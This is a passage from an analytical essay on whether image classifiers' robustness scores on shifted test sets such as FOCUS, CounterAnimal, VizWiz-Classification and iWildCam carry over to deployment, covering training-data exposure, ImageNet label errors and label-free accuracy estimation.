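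The retrained CLIP model scored 44.8% on the sketches, while an ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%. Close matches therefore account for only about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

This rules out less than it may seem to, because LAION still contained plenty of sketches after the deletions, including less similar sketches of the same animals and objects. A model trained on a thousand sketches of cats and dogs has learned something about sketches that it could hardly have learned from ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they couldn't test a CLIP model trained without any sketches because nobody can say exactly which images, such as tattoos or drawings on mugs, count as sketches.

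Similarity in a broader sense did matter. Deleting the 50 to 150 million images most similar to a test set reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. Discarding the least similar half of the 200 million images caused almost no loss in accuracy.

A web-trained model may do well on a photograph of a ship on grass because it has seen other ships on grass, even if it has never seen that photograph. The model has an ability that the ImageNet model lacks, but its score doesn't show how well it would do in settings that are also rare on the web.

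### Test photographs that are already on the web

The photographs in FOCUS are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data than photographs taken specifically for a test. They were on public web pages, usually with text nearby, before Kattakinda and Feizi found them, and anyone who collects captioned images may have collected the same ones. A caption such as "old ferry stranded in a field" names the object, so a model trained on that image and caption has practically been given the answer.

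A public image may not be in a particular collection. Most of ImageNet's validation images were on Flickr, but only 0.14% have near-duplicates in LAION. The share for FOCUS could be much higher, because search engines and collectors of captioned images both favour images with descriptive text.

The share of test photographs that a model saw in training determines how much exposure could distort the results. Suppose a model without exposure recognises 85% of objects in common settings and 65% in uncommon ones. If it saw 3% of each group in training and gets all of those right, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 19.4. With 30% exposure, accuracy rises to 89.5% and 75.5%, and the gap shrinks to 14. The gap falls in proportion to the share of photographs seen, because the model makes errors only on the rest. CLIP's location gap on FOCUS is 15 points, while ResNet-50's is 20. For exposure alone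 to explain this difference, CLIP would have to have seen about a quarter of the photographs, which seems high, though not impossible for pictures found by searching the web.

Anyone with a copy of LAION could look for near-duplicates of FOCUS's photographs and report accuracy with and without them. But companies often train published models on collections that outsiders can't search, including the one OpenAI used for CLIP. For these models, the only safe test photographs are ones nobody had put online before training ended. Releasing a test set creates further exposure, because later collections may include the photographs and their labels.

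### Tests designed for web-trained models

Most of the shifted tests above were made when ImageNet was the usual training set, and ImageNet-A consists entirely of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that such tests reflect the weaknesses of ImageNet models and may make CLIP look more robust than it is. They built CounterAnimal to test for CLIP's weaknesses instead.

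CounterAnimal has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet categories. The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the researchers removed low-quality and ambiguous ones by hand. The photographs are in two groups, one showing each animal against a common background and the other against a plausible but less common one, such as a polar bear on grass. The drop in accuracy between the two groups is meant to measure reliance on the background.

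CLIP models with various architectures and training sets all lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, though larger models and better training data reduced the loss. Wang and colleagues report that these backgrounds had limited influence on ImageNet models, and their project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes the ImageNet models as more robust than CLIP. They also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective provides no extra protection against shortcuts, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that robustness depends on the training images rather than the objective.

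Wang and colleagues chose the unusual backgrounds partly because CLIP did badly on them. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of personal reading notes, likewise describes the easy group as one where CLIP models succeed and the hard group as one where they are likely to fail. A set chosen this way will tend to be harder for CLIP than for models with different weaknesses, so the comparison with ImageNet models has the same flaw that Wang and colleagues found in earlier tests, but in reverse.

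ImageNet-A shows how strong such an effect can be. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. CounterAnimal used a milder selection, choosing backgrounds rather than individual photographs, but this is still enough to make the ranking unreliable. In later tests by Janouskova and colleagues, the image-text model had a smaller gap on CounterAnimal than the convolutional network, the opposite of what the original ranking suggests. A fairer comparison would pick rare backgrounds by counting where people photograph each animal, without using any classifier.

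Researchers also disagree about how much of CLIP's own drop is due to background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its background before classifying it. For two of the models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed with OCCAM, so reliance on the background can't fully explain them. *Concept Regions Matter* attributes most of the errors to other differences between the photographs, such as viewpoint and the size of the animal, and to confusion between similar species. Its remedy is COVAR, a set of synthetic images that varies these factors systematically for each kind of object.

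These criticisms seem right to me, because photographs of polar bears on grass and on ice probably differ in distance and season as well as background. CounterAnimal establishes that even after web-scale training, CLIP still does noticeably worse in some settings. It is much weaker evidence that the background causes this, or that ImageNet training is safer.

LAION-C (2025) avoids the problem of exposure by using artificial distortions chosen to be rare even in web-scale collections, so a model is unlikely to have trained on similar images. But these distortions don't put an object in a different setting. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial shifts correlates only weakly with robustness to natural ones, which is a reason not to substitute a LAION-C score for a score on real photographs.

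### Errors in ImageNet's labels

Effective robustness also depends on the standard accuracy being right, and ImageNet's labels contain many errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images. The annotators could consult several models' suggestions. About 12% of the original labels were found to be wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and the new labels count any of those categories as correct.

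The gains follow the pattern that Kisel and colleagues found on 625 categories. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for the image-text model SigLIP, but by only 0.05 points for EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels.

The published figures may explain why EVA-02 gained so little. Of the 48,114 images with a valid object, 4,150 have a wrong original label, so a perfect classifier would score 91.4% by the original labels. EVA-02 scores 91.3%, but it gets too few of the correctly labelled images right to reach that score on those alone, so it must have given the original, wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150. It presumably learned these mistakes from ImageNet's training images, which were labelled by the same process.

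An ImageNet model can therefore gain standard accuracy by reproducing label errors, which doesn't help it classify photographs of ships in fields. An image-text model can't easily do this, so the original labels understate its standard accuracy, and the line predicts too low a score for it under shift. The ImageNetV2 line rises by about 1.1 points for every point of standard accuracy, so the 3 points SigLIP gains from the new labels would raise its expected score by 3.3 and lower its effective robustness by the same amount. The line would also move, because ImageNet-trained models gain up to 1.2 points from the new labels. After allowing for that, the original labels overstate SigLIP's effective robustness by roughly 2 or 3 points.

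This assumes that all the labels in the shifted test are correct, but some are wrong. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in several shifted tests using the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree. They first measured how often the agreed answers are wrong on ImageNet by checking them against the new labels. They then measured how often the agreed answers contradict the labels of each shifted test, and attributed the excess over the ImageNet rate to wrong labels.

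| Test set | Contradictions on ImageNet | Contradictions on the test set | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.6% | 14.8% | 433 of 7,500 |
| ObjectNet | 5.3% | 9.0% | 436 of 18,574 |
| CounterAnimal | 2.0% | 4.8% | 293 of 13,334 |

The ImageNet figures differ because each covers only the categories in the corresponding test set.

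Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds because they count only images on which the two models agree. But the bounds hold only if the models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the shifted tests than on ImageNet, which is doubtful when the tests are designed to be misleading. If an unusual background leads both models to predict the same wrong animal, the method counts a correct label as an error. Under the new ImageNet labels, any of several objects in an image also counts as correct, while the shifted tests accept only one. Some of the images on which the models contradict the label will therefore be ones where they named another object that is also in the image.

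If wrong labels are about as common in the shifted test as in ImageNet, correcting them would raise an image-text model's accuracy on both tests by similar amounts, and its effective robustness would change little. If the error rates differ, wrong labels could account for much of an effective robustness of 1 or 2 points. Most of the data-rich networks in the 2020 comparison achieved only that much on ImageNetV2. Wrong labels are far too rare to explain CLIP's 30-point lead on sketches.

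## Whether gains on these tests carry over to deployment

Suppose a company is choosing a classifier for a product, and one candidate scores 80% on FOCUS while another scores 70%. The company might conclude that the first will classify 80% of its customers' photographs correctly, or only that it will do better than the second. If the first is a copy of the second retrained with AugMix, the company might instead conclude that AugMix will help on its customers' photographs too. One of these conclusions can be true while the others are false. If the classifiers score 60% and 50% on the customers' photographs, FOCUS ranked them correctly but overestimated their accuracy by 20 points.

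| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The score predicts accuracy in a given use | People label a random sample of photographs from that use, and the model's accuracy on them matches the forecast |
| The test ranks models correctly for that use | Many models of similar accuracy come out in nearly the same order on the test and on the sample |
| A method that raises the score also raises accuracy in use | The same model, trained several times with the method and several times without it, improves on both |

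The ranking claim needs models of similar accuracy because almost any test will place AlexNet below a recent vision transformer.

### Forecasting accuracy from the mix of settings

About 32% of the photographs in FOCUS have an uncommon location, weather condition or time of day. Few products will meet exactly that share, so the overall score on FOCUS is a poor forecast even if every label is right. The usual correction is to weight the accuracy in each setting by how often the setting occurs in use:

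$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_s w_s\, a_s$$

Here *w*ₛ is the share of photographs seen in deployment that show setting *s*, and *a*ₛ is the classifier's accuracy in that setting. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 80% of photographs in common settings and 55% in uncommon ones.

| Mix of photographs | Common | Uncommon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in FOCUS | 68% | 32% | 72% |
| Mostly familiar scenes | 95% | 5% | 79% |
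| Mostly unfamiliar scenes | 40% | 60% | 65% |

The forecasts differ by 14 points, although the classifier is the same in every row.

The weights don't have to be very precise. With these accuracies, misjudging the share of uncommon photographs by 10 points changes the forecast by only 2.5 points. But if both accuracies are 10 points too high for the product's own photographs, the forecast is also 10 points too high. The formula therefore depends mainly on the assumption that photographs within a setting are equally hard in the test and in use.

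This assumption can fail when the camera, the framing or the photographer differs. Someone who photographs a snow-covered car for a website probably walks up to it, centres it and discards blurred shots. A camera behind a windscreen records the same car from a distance, while moving, through whatever is on the glass. Both pictures would get the label "snow". If the windscreen camera lowered accuracy to 65% in common settings and 45% in uncommon ones, accuracy with the 95/5 mix would be 64%, which is 15 points below the forecast of 79%.

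One could also label blur or object size and treat each combination as a separate setting. But each added label divides the photographs into smaller groups, and a search engine can't find photographs for combinations that nobody would put online.

A more direct way to measure accuracy in use is to label a random sample of the product's own photographs. With 400 photographs and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points. But if only 5% of the photographs show uncommon settings, the sample will contain about 20 of them, with a margin of error of about 20 points. A stress test can supply hundreds of such photographs. It can reasonably forecast accuracy in use if its pictures come from the same kind of camera and photographer as the product's, the classifier chooses from the same labels, and each setting is weighted by its share of the product's photographs. FOCUS meets the first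 condition for a program that sorts pictures on the web, but not for the driving systems Kattakinda and Feizi had in mind.

### Photographs by people who need the answer

Blind people sometimes take photographs and send them to a remote helper to learn what they show. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (2023), Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari turned such pictures into a test called VizWiz-Classification. It has 8,900 photographs covering 200 of ImageNet's categories. More than a third show objects from several categories, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

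All 100 ImageNet classifiers tested did worse on these photographs than on ImageNet, by 15.7 to 42.3 percentage points. The table shows the five that did best on these photographs.

| Model | ImageNet | VizWiz-Classification | Photographs marked "no flaws" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO | 87.0% | 57.2% | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 53.5% | 56.0% |
| ViT-Large | 87.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 84.2% | 51.7% | 54.8% |
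| ViT-Base | 86.0% | 51.6% | 54.9% |

ImageNet accuracy is clearly a poor predictor of accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Even the best model scores about 30 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet, although part of the difference may arise because this test has 200 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.

FOCUS's labels for location, weather and time of day would not have revealed the main peculiarities of these photographs. Of the 7,147 with flaw labels, workers marked 53% as badly framed and 35% as blurred. Visible flaws still explain only a small part of the drop, since VOLO scores 27 points lower on the photographs marked "no flaws" than on ImageNet. The published counts imply that about half of the "no flaws" photographs were also marked as flawed. A photograph could receive both marks because each needed only two of five workers. This overlap makes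 the difference between flawed and flawless photographs look smaller than it is.

Real accuracy for blind users would probably be lower than 57%. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari started with 39,189 pictures and kept only those where at least two of five captions named a suitable ImageNet category. This left out objects that ImageNet doesn't cover and many pictures whose object people couldn't identify. A blind person would take those pictures too, and a classifier would still assign them one of its 1,000 labels.

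The ranking holds up better than the forecast, but only roughly. A common measure of how well two rankings agree is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s positions in the two rankings. The value of ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. For the five models above, the squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. These models are a hard test of whether rankings carry over, because all five are within three points of one another on ImageNet and four are within two points on the new photographs. Over all 100 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with higher accuracy on VizWiz-Classification. ImageNet is therefore useful for ruling out weak models but poor for choosing among the best ones.

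### Classifying animals at new camera traps

Ecologists usually train a classifier on photographs from existing camera traps and then use it on photographs from new traps, according to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on practical shifts of this kind. New sites differ in lighting, colour, camera angle, vegetation and how often each animal appears. The collection's iWildCam test follows the same practice. In the version that Miller and colleagues used, the training photographs came from 243 cameras and the test photographs from 48 others. This version has 182 labels, including one for photographs with no animal.

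This design avoids much of the problem with framing, because a heat or motion sensor triggers the camera both in the test and in use. The score is a fair forecast of accuracy on other cameras of the same kind in similar places. But it is less precise than a score from 42,791 independent photographs would be, because photographs from the same camera share a background. If accuracy varied between cameras with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 48 cameras would have a margin of error of about 4 points, however many photographs each camera took.

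The loss at new cameras seems to vary a lot. In the tests by Beery and her co-authors, the error rate more than doubled. But *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports an experiment on iWildCam in which performance did not fall at new cameras. The paper calls the reason unclear, but suggests that training on many cameras may have kept the network from fitting any one of them too closely. If so, ecologists may be able to reduce the loss by pooling photographs from many sites, which they can often do.

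A classifier could also keep its overall accuracy at new cameras while missing most of the rare species. Averaging the accuracy for each species would reveal this.

Accuracy at the old cameras is also an unreliable way to rank classifiers for the new ones. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at old and new cameras was only loosely related among networks trained solely on camera-trap images. An ecologist comparing classifiers should therefore test them on images from cameras left out of training.

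### ImageNet progress on practical tasks

A higher ImageNet score may also matter less once a network has been retrained for a particular job. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, retrained 19 networks on six tasks, using images that people had collected for a practical purpose. For networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the table shows how much the task score rose for every 10 additional points of ImageNet accuracy. The task scores use different measures, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

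| Task | Rise in task score per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap images | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The satellite result is uninformative because nearly every network was already above 98.5% and had little room to improve. Scores on diabetic eye disease did have room to improve. A ResNet-50 trained with more varied alterations, larger images and extra data scored 89.6 in an online competition, at least 3 points more than the networks trained without these changes. A ResNet-152 with the same additions scored 89.0, and the winning entry, which combined several models, reached 93.6. Using a network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not improve the score.

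These slopes come from only a few networks with a narrow range of ImageNet accuracies, so small gains would be hard to detect. They also don't measure robustness to a new setting. For most tasks, the researchers split one collection at random into training and test sets, and they tested the camera-trap classifiers only at locations that had appeared in training. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that any gain on ImageNet will help in practice.

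An earlier study found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that all 12 had come from the web, often through keyword searches. They suggest that ImageNet accuracy is a much better predictor of accuracy on other web pictures than on images from microscopes or clinics. Similarly, a gain on FOCUS might carry over to other photographs that people chose to publish but not to frames from a car's camera.

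Training on web images is probably of some use for practical tasks, but the benefit depends on the task. After retraining, a large CLIP model beat all the ImageNet models on four of the six tasks. Among networks with the same architecture, CLIP's training data helped on three.

### Household objects in different regions

A test can also leave out differences between regions. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on pictures of household objects from around the world, using DollarStreet (38,000 images from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 images from six regions). For each point a model gained on ImageNet, it gained on average about 1.4 points on drawings, other renditions and ObjectNet, but only 0.5 points on DollarStreet. The researchers conclude that progress on the standard tests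 has been about 2.5 times as fast as progress on photographs from around the world.

Much of this difference may come from the labels. One of their vision transformers scored 23% on DollarStreet, and retraining only its last layer on other DollarStreet photographs raised this to 77%. Such a large improvement suggests that the network already had most of the necessary information but was using the wrong labels. If ImageNet has no good label for some of the objects, a better ImageNet model can't gain anything on them, wherever the photograph comes from. On GeoDE, where the same network scored 65% before retraining, the models' total improvement was 33.5 points, a little over half the 62.8 points on the standard shifted tests.

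The same results support the claim about ranking. Across the 98 models, a linear fit to ImageNet accuracy explained 93% of the variation in DollarStreet accuracy. Models with higher ImageNet scores were usually better on these photographs too, though by fewer points than expected.

Richards and colleagues also found that models were less accurate on pictures from Africa than on pictures from Europe. On DollarStreet, this gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best, but on GeoDE it showed no clear trend. A very weak model has little accuracy to lose, so the tripling is less alarming than it sounds. If the odds of a correct answer were always half as high for African photographs, a model with 20% accuracy in Europe would have 11% in Africa, a gap of 9 points, while a model with 60% in Europe would have 43% in Africa, a gap of 17. The second model would be far better for users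 in Africa despite its larger gap. The best CLIP model's gap on DollarStreet was 17.0 points, compared with an average of 14.5 for the ResNets, so most of the increase occurred among much weaker models.

The 17-point gap is still a serious problem for anyone deploying a classifier worldwide. A forecast based only on location, weather and time of day would miss it, because photographs of two indoor kitchens can show very different stoves.

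### Methods that raise a test score

AugMix, the training method that distorts images, helped ResNet-50 in unusual weather on the original OOD-CV photographs, but its record elsewhere is mixed:

- Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that initial training with AugMix improved ResNet-50 on ImageNet but not on the two practical tasks they tried, camera traps and diabetic eye disease. RandAugment, which also alters training images, helped on both ImageNet and those tasks.
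- Richards and colleagues found that AugMix reduced the gap between regions from 5.0 to 3.1 points on GeoDE and from 15.2 to 14.2 on DollarStreet. Each figure comes from a single network, so the smaller reduction in particular could be chance.

VizWiz-Classification compares 100 models, of which 60 used some method intended to improve robustness and ten had trained on more data. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari calculated the effective robustness of each group. They found that the models with robustness methods averaged only 0.1 points above the line, and concluded that the methods provide no robustness.

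That conclusion is a little too strong, because they appear to have fitted the line to all 100 models, most of which used such a method. The 30 ordinary models lay 1.3 points below the line. Compared with those, models using robustness methods gained about 1.4 points and models trained on additional data gained about 5. A gain of 1.4 points is still small compared with a drop of 30 or more. Neither group lost noticeably less accuracy than ordinary models between the flawless and the flawed photographs.

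Gains on synthetic corruptions were also smaller on real ones. Models that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur and weather to ImageNet pictures, scored about 5.6 points higher on the flawed photographs taken by blind people. For blur alone, the difference was 4.2 points. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that researchers have tuned their methods to the artificial corruptions.

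Robustness may also disappear when a network is retrained for another task. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested this by using ResNet-50 networks to detect objects and to divide scenes into labelled regions. Two of the networks had been trained on altered images to resist synthetic corruptions. Much of the robustness remained when they left most of each network unchanged and trained only the new part. Artificial weather reduced the ordinary network's detection score by 17.6%, compared with 11.3% for the network trained with AugMix and a related method.

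When every layer was retrained, which is more common in practice, the two networks trained for robustness still lost less performance than the ordinary ResNet-50 on detection and scene labelling. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary network was the most robust. The altered training images therefore helped on two new tasks but not on the third, even though all three used the same artificial corruptions.

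Swin, a vision transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, kept its robustness best in detection and scene labelling. Yamada and Otani conclude that architecture contributes more to lasting robustness than altering the training images does. The comparison can't fully establish this, because Swin's usual training also mixes and distorts images more than ResNet-50's original training did.

There is better evidence that gains from more relevant training data carry over. When Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of their vision transformer on DollarStreet, its accuracy on GeoDE also rose, from 65% to 77%, and the gap there between Europe and Africa fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. GeoDE was collected separately and has a different set of objects, so the network can't have improved just by learning the peculiarities of DollarStreet's photographs. Richards and colleagues' result covers only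 one network, but Kattakinda and Feizi's retraining experiment on FOCUS lacked this kind of check.

### Tests on which shortcuts still pay

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to compare training methods designed for unfamiliar kinds of images. When all the methods were carefully implemented, plain training, which minimises the average error on the training images, did as well as the best specialised method. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that no specialised method has yet shown a significant improvement over plain training.

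On many popular tests, plain training often scores highest, and classifiers with higher standard accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift. The methods designed to handle shift may simply not work. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many of the tests can't show whether they work, because the tests lack the kind of shift that makes relying on a shortcut harmful. If a test contained backgrounds that misled classifiers often enough, classifiers that relied on backgrounds should do worse on it.

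Suppose classifier A ignores the background and classifies 85% of all photographs correctly. Classifier B uses the background, and classifies 92% of photographs correctly when the background fits the object and 65% when it is misleading.

| Photographs with a misleading background | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 89% |
| 26% | 85% | 85% |
| 60% | 85% | 76% |

B scores higher than A on any test where fewer than about 26% of backgrounds are misleading, even if it is quite different from the training data in other ways, so a method that turned B into A would seem harmful on such a test.

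Whether B is the worse choice depends on the use. If only 10% of the photographs in a product have misleading backgrounds, B is better there too, and the test has ranked the two correctly. The criticism applies when someone takes B's higher score as evidence that it doesn't rely on the background, or uses B where most backgrounds are misleading. Salaudeen says in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that researchers in the field tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

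Averaging can hide the problem even in a test that contains misleading photographs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search existing tests for groups of images on which the usual relationship does not hold. They found such groups in widely used tests and describe them as semantically coherent, meaning that the images in a group have something recognisable in common.

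That coherence matters because a computer searching through thousands of images will always find some on which better models happen to do worse. A group is more convincing if people can describe it in words and the pattern also appears in models that weren't used in the search. Tests built from search-engine photographs have an advantage because people choose the settings before seeing any scores. One could use FOCUS to check, for each uncommon setting, whether classifiers that are more accurate in common settings are less accurate in that one, but this would require many more than eight classifiers.

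The evidence for and against carry-over is compatible. Large differences in general ability between classifiers show up on most tests, including tests on photographs from households around the world. A small gain may come from better use of the background, and whether it carries over depends on how often the background is misleading in deployment.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company with thousands of unlabelled photographs from its product could try to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its behaviour on them. One method uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of a labelled set of ordinary photographs, and its confidence is above 0.6 on 80% of them. If its confidence is above 0.6 on only 65% of the product's photographs, its estimated accuracy there is 65%. Other methods measure how often two models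 agree, or whether the classifier's answer stays the same after small changes to the image.

Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' real accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows six of the test sets.

| Test set | What differs from the training data | Best correlation | Effective methods |
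|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt collection | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| ObjectNet | Room, camera angle and rotation | 0.97 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0 of 10 |
| Terra Incognita | New cameras | 0.44 | 0 of 10 |

Nearly every method ranked models well on NICO++, the test in the table built from search-engine photographs. None was effective on the two camera-trap tests, which are closer to a real deployment. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because its backgrounds mostly change how the pictures look without changing how appearance relates to the label.

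The choice of models doesn't explain the contrast between NICO++ and Terra Incognita. For each setting in both tests, the researchers trained five copies of each of six kinds of model. Models of different kinds are likely to differ more than copies of the same kind, so this should have made ranking easier on both tests. A method that ranks classifiers well on web photographs of objects in unusual settings may therefore not help choose one for new cameras.

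The failures on Waterbirds are partly due to how the test works. The test pastes birds onto backgrounds, and Yu and colleagues evaluated only water birds on land. Two of the methods had correlations of −0.96 and −0.88, so choosing the model they rated highest would have meant choosing one of the worst. Both methods compare the mix of labels a model predicts with the true mix in the ordinary photographs. When every picture shows a water bird, a perfect model predicts only water birds. It gets a low rating because its predictions are very different from the ordinary mix.

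The researchers' explanation, overconfidence, is probably also right for many of the methods. A model that relies on the background can label a duck on land a land bird with high confidence, and a method based on confidence will count that answer as probably correct. When the researchers divided another test by category instead of by a shortcut, the methods no longer failed. Confidence-based methods are therefore least reliable for the errors that stress tests like FOCUS are designed to expose.

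Ranking models is also easier than estimating their accuracy. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such estimates with FRAP, a method that blends the classifier's predictions with CLIP's and uses the blend in place of the missing labels. Over 18 groups of test data, its estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method and 8.5 for the confidence method described above. FRAP was the most accurate method on six of the 18 groups, and its average error ranged from about 2 to 12 points across groups.

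CLIP is a useful check when it makes different mistakes from the classifier, but in uncommon settings both may be wrong for the same reason, because CLIP is less accurate there too. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the second model generalises.

These estimates are too rough to replace labels, because their average error of 6.5 points is nearly as large as the difference between the forecasts for FOCUS's mix and the 95/5 mix. For a classifier that is right about 75% of the time, a person could estimate accuracy about as well, on average, by labelling 30 random photographs from the product.
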